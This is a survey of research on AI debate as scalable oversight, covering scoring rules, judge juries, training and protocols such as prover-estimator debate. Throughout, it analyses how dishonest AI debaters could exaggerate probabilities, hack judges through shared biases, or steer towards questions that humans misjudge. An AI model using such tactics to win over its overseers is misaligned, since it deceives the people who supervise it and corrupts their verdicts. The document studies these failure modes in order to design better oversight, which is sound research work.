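Debaters may need to state probabilities when they are uncertain. Barnes and Christiano noticed that rewarding the winner can then encourage exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the claim is true, 99.99% looks like the better answer, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. With rewards of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, the honest debater averages −0.96.

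Barnes and Christiano's solution is to train debaters to maximise a score that depends on the probability they gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the scores are:

| | Claim is true (98% of cases) | Claim is false (2% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater says 98% | −0.029 | −5.64 | −0.14 |
| Dishonest debater says 99.99% | −0.0001 | −13.29 | −0.27 |

The dishonest debater still does slightly better in 98 cases out of 100, but loses so badly in the other two that honesty has the higher average. This works for any probability. If a claim is true with probability p and a debater says q, the debater's average score is:

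p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

This average is highest when q equals p, so any exaggeration or understatement lowers it. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The correct incentive may take time to appear in training because it comes from the few claims that turn out to be false. The honest debater's lead of about 0.12 would reach two standard errors only after roughly 300 claims, about six of them false. A developer who looked at a few dozen claims might see no false ones, and the exaggerating debater would then seem slightly better.

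The rule also depends on someone finding out whether the claim is true. If that person makes mistakes, debaters learn to predict the verdict instead of the truth. Suppose 98% of these claims are true, and a judge accepts all of the true ones and half of the false ones. The judge will accept 99% of the claims, so a debater scores best by saying 99%. If the judge accepts more than about 81% of the false claims, saying 99.99% once again scores better than saying 98%.

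Errors in both directions have a larger effect. A judge who reaches the wrong verdict on 12% of true claims and 12% of false ones would accept only 86% of claims that are 98% likely to be true, so a debater who knew the true probability would still learn to say 86%. Michael and colleagues' judges made errors at this rate even when they were nearly certain, so training on verdicts like theirs couldn't teach debaters to distinguish 98% from 99.99%. Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments often required that sort of precision.

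Probabilities can also misrepresent what a debater knows when two claims depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and together refute the honest answer. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but not which. If the honest debater gives each claim a 50% chance, a judge who treats the claims as independent would infer a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters give their probability for the second claim on the assumption that the first is true. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance of being true if A is.

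This lets the honest debater state exactly what they know about an obfuscated argument. But to score the statement, someone still has to find out whether A or B is false, and neither debater knows which.

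## Several judges, better judges and help for judges

A judge who does only slightly better than a coin toss may be more useful as part of a group. Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this is true in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that every judge has the same chance p of being right, and that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority of three judges is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability:

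p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that majority votes can strengthen weakly good judgments or make weakly bad ones worse. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. At that rate, a majority of three independent judges would be right 61% of the time, a majority of seven 66%, and a majority of 101 about 94%. If each judge were right only 46% of the time, a majority of three would be right 44% of the time and a majority of 101 about 21%.

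In training, three people's time may be better spent judging separate debates than judging the same one as a panel. If their errors are random, a developer needs about 75 panel verdicts, which take about 220 individual verdicts, for the honest debater's average reward to be two standard errors above zero. If each person judges a different debate, 170 individual verdicts are enough. Panels make more sense when a single verdict matters, as when people must approve or block a risky action, or when voting changes which kinds of mistake decide the verdict.

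### When judges make the same mistakes

All the judges of a debate read the same words, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the honest debater leaves out the decisive quotation, every judge misses it. If the false answer matches a common intuition, most judges will share that intuition.

In the detective debates, 72% of the judges who explained their verdicts identified the culprit in the quarterback story, but only 29% did in the briefcase story. If we apply the jury theorem to each story separately, a panel of seven would be right 90% of the time about the quarterback and 11% of the time about the briefcase. Adding judges would make a wrong verdict on the briefcase more likely. A developer who saw only the verdicts might take near-unanimity as a sign that the panel was right both times.

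Shared noise limits a panel's accuracy even when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each judge alone would be right 57.6% of the time, and a quarter of the variance in their impressions comes from something that affects them all equally, such as one badly worded turn. Averaging the impressions of any number of judges then works no better than averaging those of four independent judges, and accuracy can't exceed 65%.

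*SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge panels drawn from five AI judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best individual judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. People probably differ from each other more than these models do, but their errors may still be correlated.

### What happened when people voted or talked

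After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. They combined answers that people had given on their own, so the members of a group never met. In one version, the majority decided. In another, each vote counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, so one person with a confidence of 90 could outvote two with a confidence of 40.

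The researchers also had people answer on their own and then discuss the debate. Some joined an online chat with other participants and a neutral coordinator, who closed it after 3 to 10 minutes. Others exchanged messages with two AI systems, each assigned to argue for one of the answers, without being told whom they were talking to.

| Procedure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
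|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote (the same 72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI systems (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Accuracy rose by 19.4 points with both kinds of voting, and both gains were significant (p = .028), but they were large partly because the groups started low. Across the three debate conditions, individual judges were right 58.6% of the time after reading. The jury theorem predicts that a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time. The observed figure was almost the same, at 62.5%, but its margin of error is about 11 points, so the experiment can't show that three people judge better than one. It also can't show that weighting votes by confidence helps, since the weighted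 vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority.

Discussion among people did not improve their accuracy. Six of the 127 switched to the right answer while talking and seven switched away from it, yet average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with the AI systems moved nine people to the right answer and six away from it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is somewhat surprising, because research on group judgment often finds that discussion helps. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which a minute of discussion improved small groups' answers. But much of that research concerns numerical estimates, where one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Two people who disagree about which debater is right have no middle answer to settle on.

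When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged as a panel, the majority's view tended to prevail whether or not it was right. A judge in the minority changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority.

The groups' starting beliefs mattered more than the way they combined their votes. After the debate, a simple majority vote was right in 83% of the groups where most members had started with a correct general belief about the topic, but in only 42% of those where most had started with a false one. Carro and colleagues formed equal numbers of each kind of group. If groups were instead chosen at random from a population where four out of five people held the false belief, about 90% would have a mistaken majority, and overall the groups would be right about 46% of the time. A single judge from the same population would be right about 49% of the time,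 so a panel would do slightly worse than one judge on a common misconception.

### Juries against judge hacking

Voting could also make judge hacking harder. As Carro and colleagues describe it, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes a theoretical argument for this. It shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and proposes diverse juries as a possible remedy.

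Suppose judges are normally right 70% of the time, and a dishonest debater finds a trick that lowers this to 40% for only some of them. If all three members of a jury are susceptible, the majority is right 35% of the time. If only one member is susceptible, the majority is right 66% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the honest debater averages −0.30 in the first case and +0.32 in the second, so training would still favour honesty in the second case.

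The protection depends on different people falling for different tricks. The COVID-19 experiment gives some sign that they do, since judges with mainstream views seemed to trust a misleading consultant more than sceptics did. But if nearly everyone prefers longer arguments or the first speaker, recruiting people of different ages, professions or politics won't help.

A debater in training would also look for a trick that works on two jurors out of three. Drawing jurors at random from a large pool makes this harder because the debater can't tailor an argument to particular people, but it can still learn what works on most of the pool. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested something easier, since their debaters argued for fixed answers and could not search for the claims that a jury would find hardest to judge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider that search crucial.

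Weighting votes by confidence could make judge hacking easier. The detective debates weakly suggest that a trick can make people surer of the wrong answer, which would also give their votes more weight. A safer scheme might weight people by how well their past confidence matched their accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes testing both giving less weight to verdicts that a judge is unsure of and giving less weight to poorly calibrated judges.

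Juries also take up several people's attention instead of one's, and human attention is already scarce. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's expertise. A jury might reduce bias, but it does little for verification, since seven people who didn't see a coin land know no more about the result than one person who didn't see it.

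### Whether some people are better judges

The alternative to using more judges is to use better ones. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the judges' average accuracy was 84%, but every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. The top two judged a total of 36 debates and got all of them right.

Chance must explain some of this, because the 19 participants judged an average of about eight of these debates each. Even if they had all been equally skilled, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the perfect scores. Someone with a true accuracy of 84% would get 18 debates out of 18 right only about 4% of the time, so two people would be fairly unlikely to do it.

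Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates differences between judges from chance. Its estimates imply that a typical judge is right about 86% of the time, one who is a standard deviation more skilled about 90%, and one who is a standard deviation less skilled about 79%. These differences are meaningful but much smaller than the raw scores suggest. The judges had different amounts of practice, and some were on the research team, so the estimates don't show whether the better ones had a lasting talent.

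Judges seem to have differed much more in AI consultancies, where the same calculation gives a range from 52% to 97%. This estimate is very uncertain because there were only 76 consultancies. A wider range would make sense if getting the truth out of a single AI system takes a skill that some people lack, and if an opposing debater partly makes up for that lack.

If these estimates are about right, a short test wouldn't help much in selecting judges. Keeping the half who scored best on eight debates would raise average accuracy by less than two percentage points, because the ranking would mostly reflect luck. Testing each judge on fifty debates would raise it by about three. The benefit could be greater on harder questions, if judges differ more there.

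#### The comparison with superforecasters

Research on forecasting makes Irving and Askell hopeful that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed ahead for years, so they hadn't just been lucky. They succeeded partly because of particular methods and habits of thought, and they did better with practice and when they worked in teams. Ordinary forecasters who received brief training in probability were still more accurate one or two years later.

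The comparison with forecasters is weaker in two respects. Forecasters eventually find out what happened, whereas debate is meant for questions where nobody can check the verdict. Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts will also adapt to that judge's weaknesses, while world events don't adapt to a forecaster's. So a judge who does very well against today's debaters may have a weakness that none of them has found yet.

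Irving and Askell suggest selecting judges without knowing the true answers, by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. Khan and colleagues did something similar when they kept judges who agreed with each other and explained their verdicts well. But selecting for agreement risks rewarding shared mistakes. A developer who removed everyone who disagreed with the majority might be left with judges who all fall for the same trick, and would lose the diversity that makes a jury useful.

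#### Whether the skill carries over

A superjudge for science fiction stories is of little use if the skill doesn't carry over to other subjects. Irving and Askell regard this as necessary for trusting debate, since developers would have to test judges on questions with known answers and then rely on them for questions whose answers aren't known. They hope judging skill carries over better than expertise does, and note that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

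A real test of this is hard to find. The nearest is probably the small pilot in which five of Khan and colleagues' judges moved from stories to computer code, but the dishonest debaters were too weak to test the judges' skill.

A proper test of whether judging skill carries over between subjects would have to be large. Suppose it carried over perfectly, and judges differed as much as Michael and colleagues' model implies. If each person judged eight debates on one subject and eight on another, the correlation between their two scores would be only about 0.16, because each score would be mostly luck. An experiment with 20 judges would probably not detect a correlation that small. Fifty debates on each subject would raise the expected correlation to about 0.55.

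#### Training

Michael and colleagues held regular sessions in which participants reviewed debates and consultancies that had gone wrong. Much of the advice was about how to question a consultant. Judges learned to describe what would have to be true of the story if the other answer were right, and to challenge the consultant to disprove it. They also learned to ask for longer versions of quotations, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned. Finally, they learned not to trust a consultant just for answering questions willingly, since a dishonest one could be just as cooperative.

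The researchers didn't compare judges who attended these sessions with judges who hadn't, so it isn't clear how much the advice helped. They recommend calibration training and continuous feedback for future judges. Feedback seems most likely to help with errors that a judge can recognise afterwards, such as ending a debate too early. It may help less with order effects, which practice didn't remove in the psychology experiments.

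### Help while the judge is deciding

A developer can also help judges as they choose. The simplest aid is a reminder to look for concrete evidence, check whether each side has answered the other, and ignore length and jargon. Small improvements could matter in close debates. In the model of the choice, if the true side leads by 0.2 units and a cue worth 0.22 units favours the false side, the judge is right 49% of the time. If a reminder halves the cue's effect, accuracy rises to 54% and honesty becomes the winning strategy.

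No published debate experiment seems to have tested such a checklist. In one of the detective stories, judges who cited physical evidence tended to reach better verdicts, but they had chosen to look at it without being told to. Judges who were instructed to look at it might do so less well.

Courts have more experience with this sort of help, because judges give jurors directions on how to assess evidence. Many people have mistaken beliefs about memory, and Helm (2021) argues in *Evaluating witness testimony* that the usual directions about eyewitnesses do little to correct them or to help jurors apply what they've learned. She designed a new direction based on research into what makes such instructions effective. In a mock trial experiment with 411 participants, it did more than a basic direction to change what jurors knew and to help them apply it to the facts of the case.

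This suggests that debate judges need more than a warning that arguments can mislead. A useful direction would explain how a particular trick works and show how to check for it in the debate. For example, it might ask the judge to restate a jargon-filled argument in ordinary words and see whether any argument remains. But Helm's results are about what jurors knew and how they applied it, and don't show that jurors reached more correct verdicts. Unlike a witness with a false memory, a debater would also have practised against the direction in training, and could learn to present its argument in a form that passes the check.

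#### AI assistants

Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, describes a more ambitious aid that her team at Google DeepMind built for people who rate the factual accuracy of AI answers. An AI assistant searches for evidence and writes a report, which the rater reads before deciding. Raters can improve on average and still trust the assistant too much. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, and raters working alone are right 70% of the time, whether or not the assistant is right. With its help, they're right 90% of the time when it's right and 40% when it's wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 80%, but their accuracy on the questions the assistant gets wrong falls by 30 points. They also sometimes trust it too little, rejecting one in ten of its correct conclusions.

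Bridgers suggests several ways to encourage the right amount of trust in the assistant, such as leaving out its verdict, showing all the search results instead of only those it cites, or presenting reasons for both verdicts. She had no results to report at the time, and the research suggestions that Recchia and colleagues later tested didn't help.

Debate judges probably benefit most from tools that check or organise information without giving an opinion. Software that verifies quotations is one example, and an assistant could also list the questions that each debater hasn't answered, which the judges of the physics debates struggled to remember. If every juror consults the same assistant for a recommended winner and tends to believe it, they will all make its mistakes, and their votes will no longer be independent even if the jurors are very different.

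AISI asks researchers to find out whether people ignore such assistants or follow them uncritically, and whether questioning the stronger model directly helps people tell when it's wrong. It also asks whether raters can learn how much time to spend on each choice. Very easy and very hard choices should both be quick, because more thought changes little in either case. A debate judge would therefore have to recognise when there is nothing more to learn from the arguments, which Michael and colleagues' judges often failed to do.

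The agenda also calls for experiments on stability, meaning whether small changes to what people see produce very different results. For debate, researchers could reword one turn without changing its content and show each version to different judges. If the verdicts change substantially, the debate was probably close and the wording decided it. Nobody needs to know the true answer to run this test, so developers could use it on the questions that debate is meant for.

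## Protocols that allow for human error

With panels, training and checklists, people still have to choose between two whole arguments. Several theorists have tried to design debates in which a person answers small questions instead, and the rules turn the answers into a reward for each side.

These designs all start from a hypothetical procedure that would settle the question if people had unlimited time. The procedure has a very large number of small steps, some of which require human judgement, such as deciding whether a contract clause is ambiguous. Carrying out the whole procedure would take too long, so the debaters predict its result and a person checks only a small part of it.

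The mathematics models human judgement as an oracle, a source that can be consulted but not inspected. The correct answer is defined as whatever the long procedure would produce if run in full using the oracle's answers. A proof can therefore show that a short debate reaches the same result as the long procedure, but not that this result is true. In an online comment, Irving warns that systematic human bias can spoil the long procedure before the rules of debate apply. His example is safety research done by AI systems, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

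### Checking one step of a long argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage matters, but having an expert read a whole contract for each training reward would be far too expensive. In the paper's basic protocol, one debater writes out all of its reasoning, the other names a step it thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step.

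The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same no matter how long the argument is.

In return, the debaters must produce an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. This requirement deals with obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater can go through the steps one by one until it finds the flaw. But the protocol can't help with conclusions that nobody knows how to justify in this way.

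People often disagree about a step, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. One debater predicts that 75% of people would find such a flaw in one of the studies. If the other debater objects, raters look at that study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

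This version is efficient only if small changes in people's answers have a limited effect on the result. If the probability of each answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result must change by less than K points, where K is a fixed number. The number of human answers required grows with the square of K and can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers on the disputed step, because it tests the debater's prediction to within 1/600. A better proof might reduce this number, but even an ordinary survey would need 67,500 answers for a standard error of 1/600.

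The raters can disagree, but the protocol treats the share who give each answer as correct by definition. If 75% of them see a flaw that isn't there, a debater who predicts 75% wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the case where people answer some questions wrongly as an open problem.

### How little a judge needs to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how much of a debate a judge has to read. They call this number the debate query complexity, and measure it in bits, which are single yes-or-no values. Suppose the answer comes from a calculation with s elementary steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other names a step to dispute. The judge reads the number of that step, its claimed result and its two inputs, which takes at most:

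log₂ s + 3 bits

The judge reads 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps and 43 for one with a trillion. The judge can't read many fewer. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits, and choosing at random which bits to read would save only about three.

Most of what the judge reads is the number of the disputed step, so there is only one step to judge. However, the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how the amount the judge reads would change if the debate included questions about human values.

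Human error is more dangerous when the verdict depends on one step. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 correct steps and people misjudge 1% of them. A critic that picked a step at random would win 1% of the time. But a critic that has learned which steps people misjudge has about ten to choose from and can win almost every time. To prevent this, the honest debater would have to know which steps people misjudge and find an argument that avoids them.

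### Prover-estimator debate

Some arguments are too long to write out. A debater can then reveal only part of the argument at a time, which brings back the problem of flaws that neither side can find. The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 gives the debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its claim into sub-claims, while the estimator says how likely they are to be true. The debate goes as follows:

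1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the first estimate in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same rule.
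5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that sub-claim.
6. Once a sub-claim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimate was from the person's answer.

The prover also receives a starting reward, which is larger when the estimator rates the prover's answer as likely. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise with each round so an honest prover can recover earlier losses.

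#### An example with four trials

Suppose the prover truthfully claims that a drug works. The evidence is four trials, and the conclusion holds if at least three are sound. In this example, all four are sound. With one round of splitting, the prover can earn at most 0.25 from the starting reward, 0.5 from the consistency check in step 4 and 1 from the human check.

An honest estimator says 100% throughout, and the prover earns 0.25. A dishonest estimator might instead give the drug only a 40% chance of working. The prover replies that this is too low and presents the four trials.

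To stay consistent, the estimator can assign a 60% chance to two of the trials being unsound, without identifying them. This implies a 70% chance that each trial is sound. The prover can then pick any trial and argue that 70% is too low. When a person finds that the trial is sound, the prover gains 0.30. If the estimator instead admits that all four trials are sound, it contradicts its earlier 40%, and the prover gains 0.30 from the consistency check.

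| Average reward for the prover | Estimator is honest | Estimator says 40%, then 70% per trial | Estimator says 40%, then 100% per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reward | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Consistency check | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Human check | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The estimator loses 0.40 by lying and 0.25 by telling the truth. The person only has to decide whether one trial is sound, not whether the drug works.

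#### When neither side can find the flaw

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. In earlier versions of debate, the honest debater had to choose one sub-claim to attack and would usually choose a true one.

The estimator reports that exactly one sub-claim is false, without having to choose which. It gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and the original claim no chance. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check. If the prover picks a sub-claim and objects that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. It also receives no starting reward. An honest prover with a suitable argument for a true answer would have earned 0.25, so the prover does better to be honest.

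A dishonest prover can gain an advantage only if it knows more about where the flaw is than the estimates reflect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with moderately more computing power than the prover can give estimates that the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. The computing power required in their proof grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim, so the prover must split claims into small groups of sub-claims.

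The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not how to train one. It constructs the estimator by correcting estimates against the true answers, which a developer wouldn't have. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so an individual debate can still reward the wrong side.

### The true arguments that stability excludes

An estimator can also cast doubt on a true argument without pointing to a flaw. To protect honest provers, the protocol requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A number called ρ (rho) measures stability. If each sub-claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, no matter how the errors combine.

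For the four trials, ρ is 2, because it takes two unsound trials to overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. If 40 of 60 studies support the drug, ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before it lost its majority, so ρ is 4.

An argument with ten steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 10. Suppose the argument is true, but the debate uses the stakes from the drug example, which suit a ρ of 2. A dishonest estimator can say that the conclusion has a 40% chance of being true and that there is a 60% chance that exactly one step is wrong. Each step would then have a 94% chance of being right. The prover gets only 0.06 from the human check and 0.16 in total, compared with 0.25 when the estimator is honest, so the estimator now gains by lying.

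The developer could set the stakes for a ρ of 10, but the starting reward would then be only 0.01. After five rounds of splitting, it would have to be one millionth of the largest reward at stake, so the developer would need an enormous number of debates to detect the benefit of honesty.

The protocol excludes long mathematical proofs and other arguments that fail if any step is wrong, even when both debaters know that the argument is correct. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The protocol also excludes arguments with sub-claims that the prover can't itself judge true or false. The prover needs only one stable argument for each true answer, but an expert who trusts a conclusion from experience may not have one.

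These restrictions affect only true claims. The estimator can still defeat an unstable argument for a false claim. If a question has no stable argument, the protocol rejects both true and false answers.

The first version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found it and corrected the definition of stability. The original definition used the probability of each sub-claim given others, while the July 2026 version uses each sub-claim's overall probability. This allows for an estimator that treats sub-claims as correlated, as in the example where two trials are unsound together.

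The last step of the protocol, where the stakes are highest, still relies on a person's answer. If people wrongly reject sound trials, an estimator that predicts this can output 0% throughout, and an honest prover receives no reward. UK AISI's list of open problems includes whether the estimator could block questions that exploit a systematic human bias.

### Surviving wrong answers in unknown places

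*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater defends a claim and the other, the critic, attacks it. The critic may replace the human answers to at most a fraction ε of questions with any answers it chooses.

If the critic can't win even with this power, the conclusion doesn't depend on any small set of human answers being right. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only if some argument for the claim would survive every set of errors of this size. If the critic can replace one answer, the argument from four trials survives, but an argument with ten essential steps does not.

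The critic can't list every answer it would replace, because there are too many possible questions. Instead, the developer uses a copy of the critic saved at the start of the debate, much like the copies used in cross-examination. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, the developer asks the copy whether to reject that answer, then resets the copy.

Random sampling keeps the copy within its limit. If ε is 1% and the developer tests the copy on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, it should reject about ten. A copy that rejects 3% of questions would reject about 30, which is hard to mistake for chance. The copy can't behave well only during tests, because it can't tell a test question from a real one. The test needs no human answers, because the developer only has to count the rejections.

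However, the copy must decide which answers to reject before the debate begins, which could be very difficult. According to the post, it is also less clear what the protocol can guarantee for debaters with realistic limits on their computing power.

#### One per cent of which questions

The limit depends on which collection of questions the developer samples from. If the developer samples from the questions people normally face, people might be wrong on only 1% of them, but trained debaters could steer towards the unusual questions that people get wrong. If half the questions in the debates came from that 1%, people would be wrong at least half the time.

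The other option is to sample from the questions that come up in debates between trained debaters. The developer can observe these questions directly, but must still assume that people answer all but a fraction ε of them correctly, and people may have little experience with such questions.

A broad collection also gives the critic too much power. Suppose it contains a million questions and ε is 1%, so the critic can replace the answers to 10,000 of them. If a debate depends on only 100 answers, the critic could replace them all. A reader of the post raised this objection with an example from computer science, where the questions that matter to one problem are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. The objection seems to apply to the proposed protocol, because the critic knows what the debate is about before the developer saves the copy.

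#### Whether anyone can measure ε

The same reader asked how a developer could choose ε when nobody knows the true answers to many of the questions. An experiment can measure how often people are wrong only on questions with known answers.

A reply to the comment suggests two ways to proceed. One is that the developer could give some of the questions to a larger team with more expertise and time, and see how often the ordinary judges disagree with it. This gives some idea of ε if the team's answers are more accurate, but it misses mistakes that the team and the judges share. The developer also needs to know which collection of questions to sample.

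The other suggestion is for the developer to raise ε until it starts to prevent the AI system from doing useful work, then lower it slightly. This "isn't amazing", according to the reply. It gives as much protection as it can while still allowing useful work, but doesn't show whether that is enough. If the developer settles on 2% and people are wrong on 5% of the questions, the guarantee doesn't apply.

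The accuracy figures from debate experiments don show how often people would answer the small questions in this protocol incorrectly. Even the 12% error rate in Khan and colleagues' story debates is for verdicts on whole debates.

#### Doing without the second debater

If a procedure can tolerate some wrong human answers, a developer may not need a debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of which tells the truth. In their protocol, a single AI system carries out the procedure and reports the human answer it used at each step. The judge asks people about a random sample of the steps.

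If the result stays the same unless more than 1% of the answers are wrong, a dishonest system must falsify more than 1% of them to change it. A judge who checks 300 answers at random then has at least a 95% chance of catching a false one, whether the procedure uses ten thousand answers or a million. Cryptographic methods verify that the system combined the answers correctly.

This can't work when the result depends on every answer, because the judge would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues think many tasks could become robust if developers rephrased questions or took the majority answer of several people. However, a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share.

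### Evidence that fails together

Even if people answer every small question well, someone still has to combine the answers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to do this when pieces of evidence depend on each other. They focus on AI systems that carry out safety research and then help people judge whether the next AI system is safe to deploy.

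Suppose ten studies have each found no sign that the new system is dangerous. If it were dangerous, each study would have a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. But suppose they all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and every study would fail if it were. Then the chance that all ten would miss the danger is at least 5%, around 8,000 times higher. A judge could assess each study correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

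In a debate, an opponent could point out the shared assumption. This works if the opponent knows about it and the judge can tell how much it matters. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some connections will be unknown, and that a group of studies can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent.

Prover-estimator debate partly answers this criticism, because the estimator can estimate how likely the sub-claims are to fail together. But it has to consider every combination, and there are 16 for four sub-claims, 1,024 for ten and over a quadrillion for fifty. The prover could divide fifty studies into smaller groups, but the estimator would then have no direct way to describe a connection between studies in different groups.

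Using less evidence would make the connections simpler, but if an AI system chooses the few studies that matter most, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest looking to forecasting and to safety engineering, where some researchers propose drawing a network that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which others.

Splitting a question may not always produce easy sub-questions. For example, part of a safety assessment might be judging how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to another, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but researchers don't yet know how often this is true.

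### No trials with human judges

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these protocols with human judges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used Lean to check their main result on doubly-efficient debate, which confirms the mathematics but not the assumptions about people. The 2026 paper on debate query complexity lists tests with real language models as future work.

When Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate, they replaced the human judge with two commercial AI models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0. They assumed that anyone with basic reading skills could answer the questions, so a strong model could answer in a person's place. They took a majority vote over several checks to make the judgements more stable.

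Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, which also narrowed a dispute to a small claim, are still the closest thing to a human trial. But the rules did not formally allow for judges' mistakes, and the researchers did not measure how often judges got the final claim wrong. An experiment could measure this fairly cheaply by giving non-experts small claims from debates that experts have already settled. Letting debaters choose the claims would then also show how much the error rate rises when someone is looking for claims the judge will get wrong.
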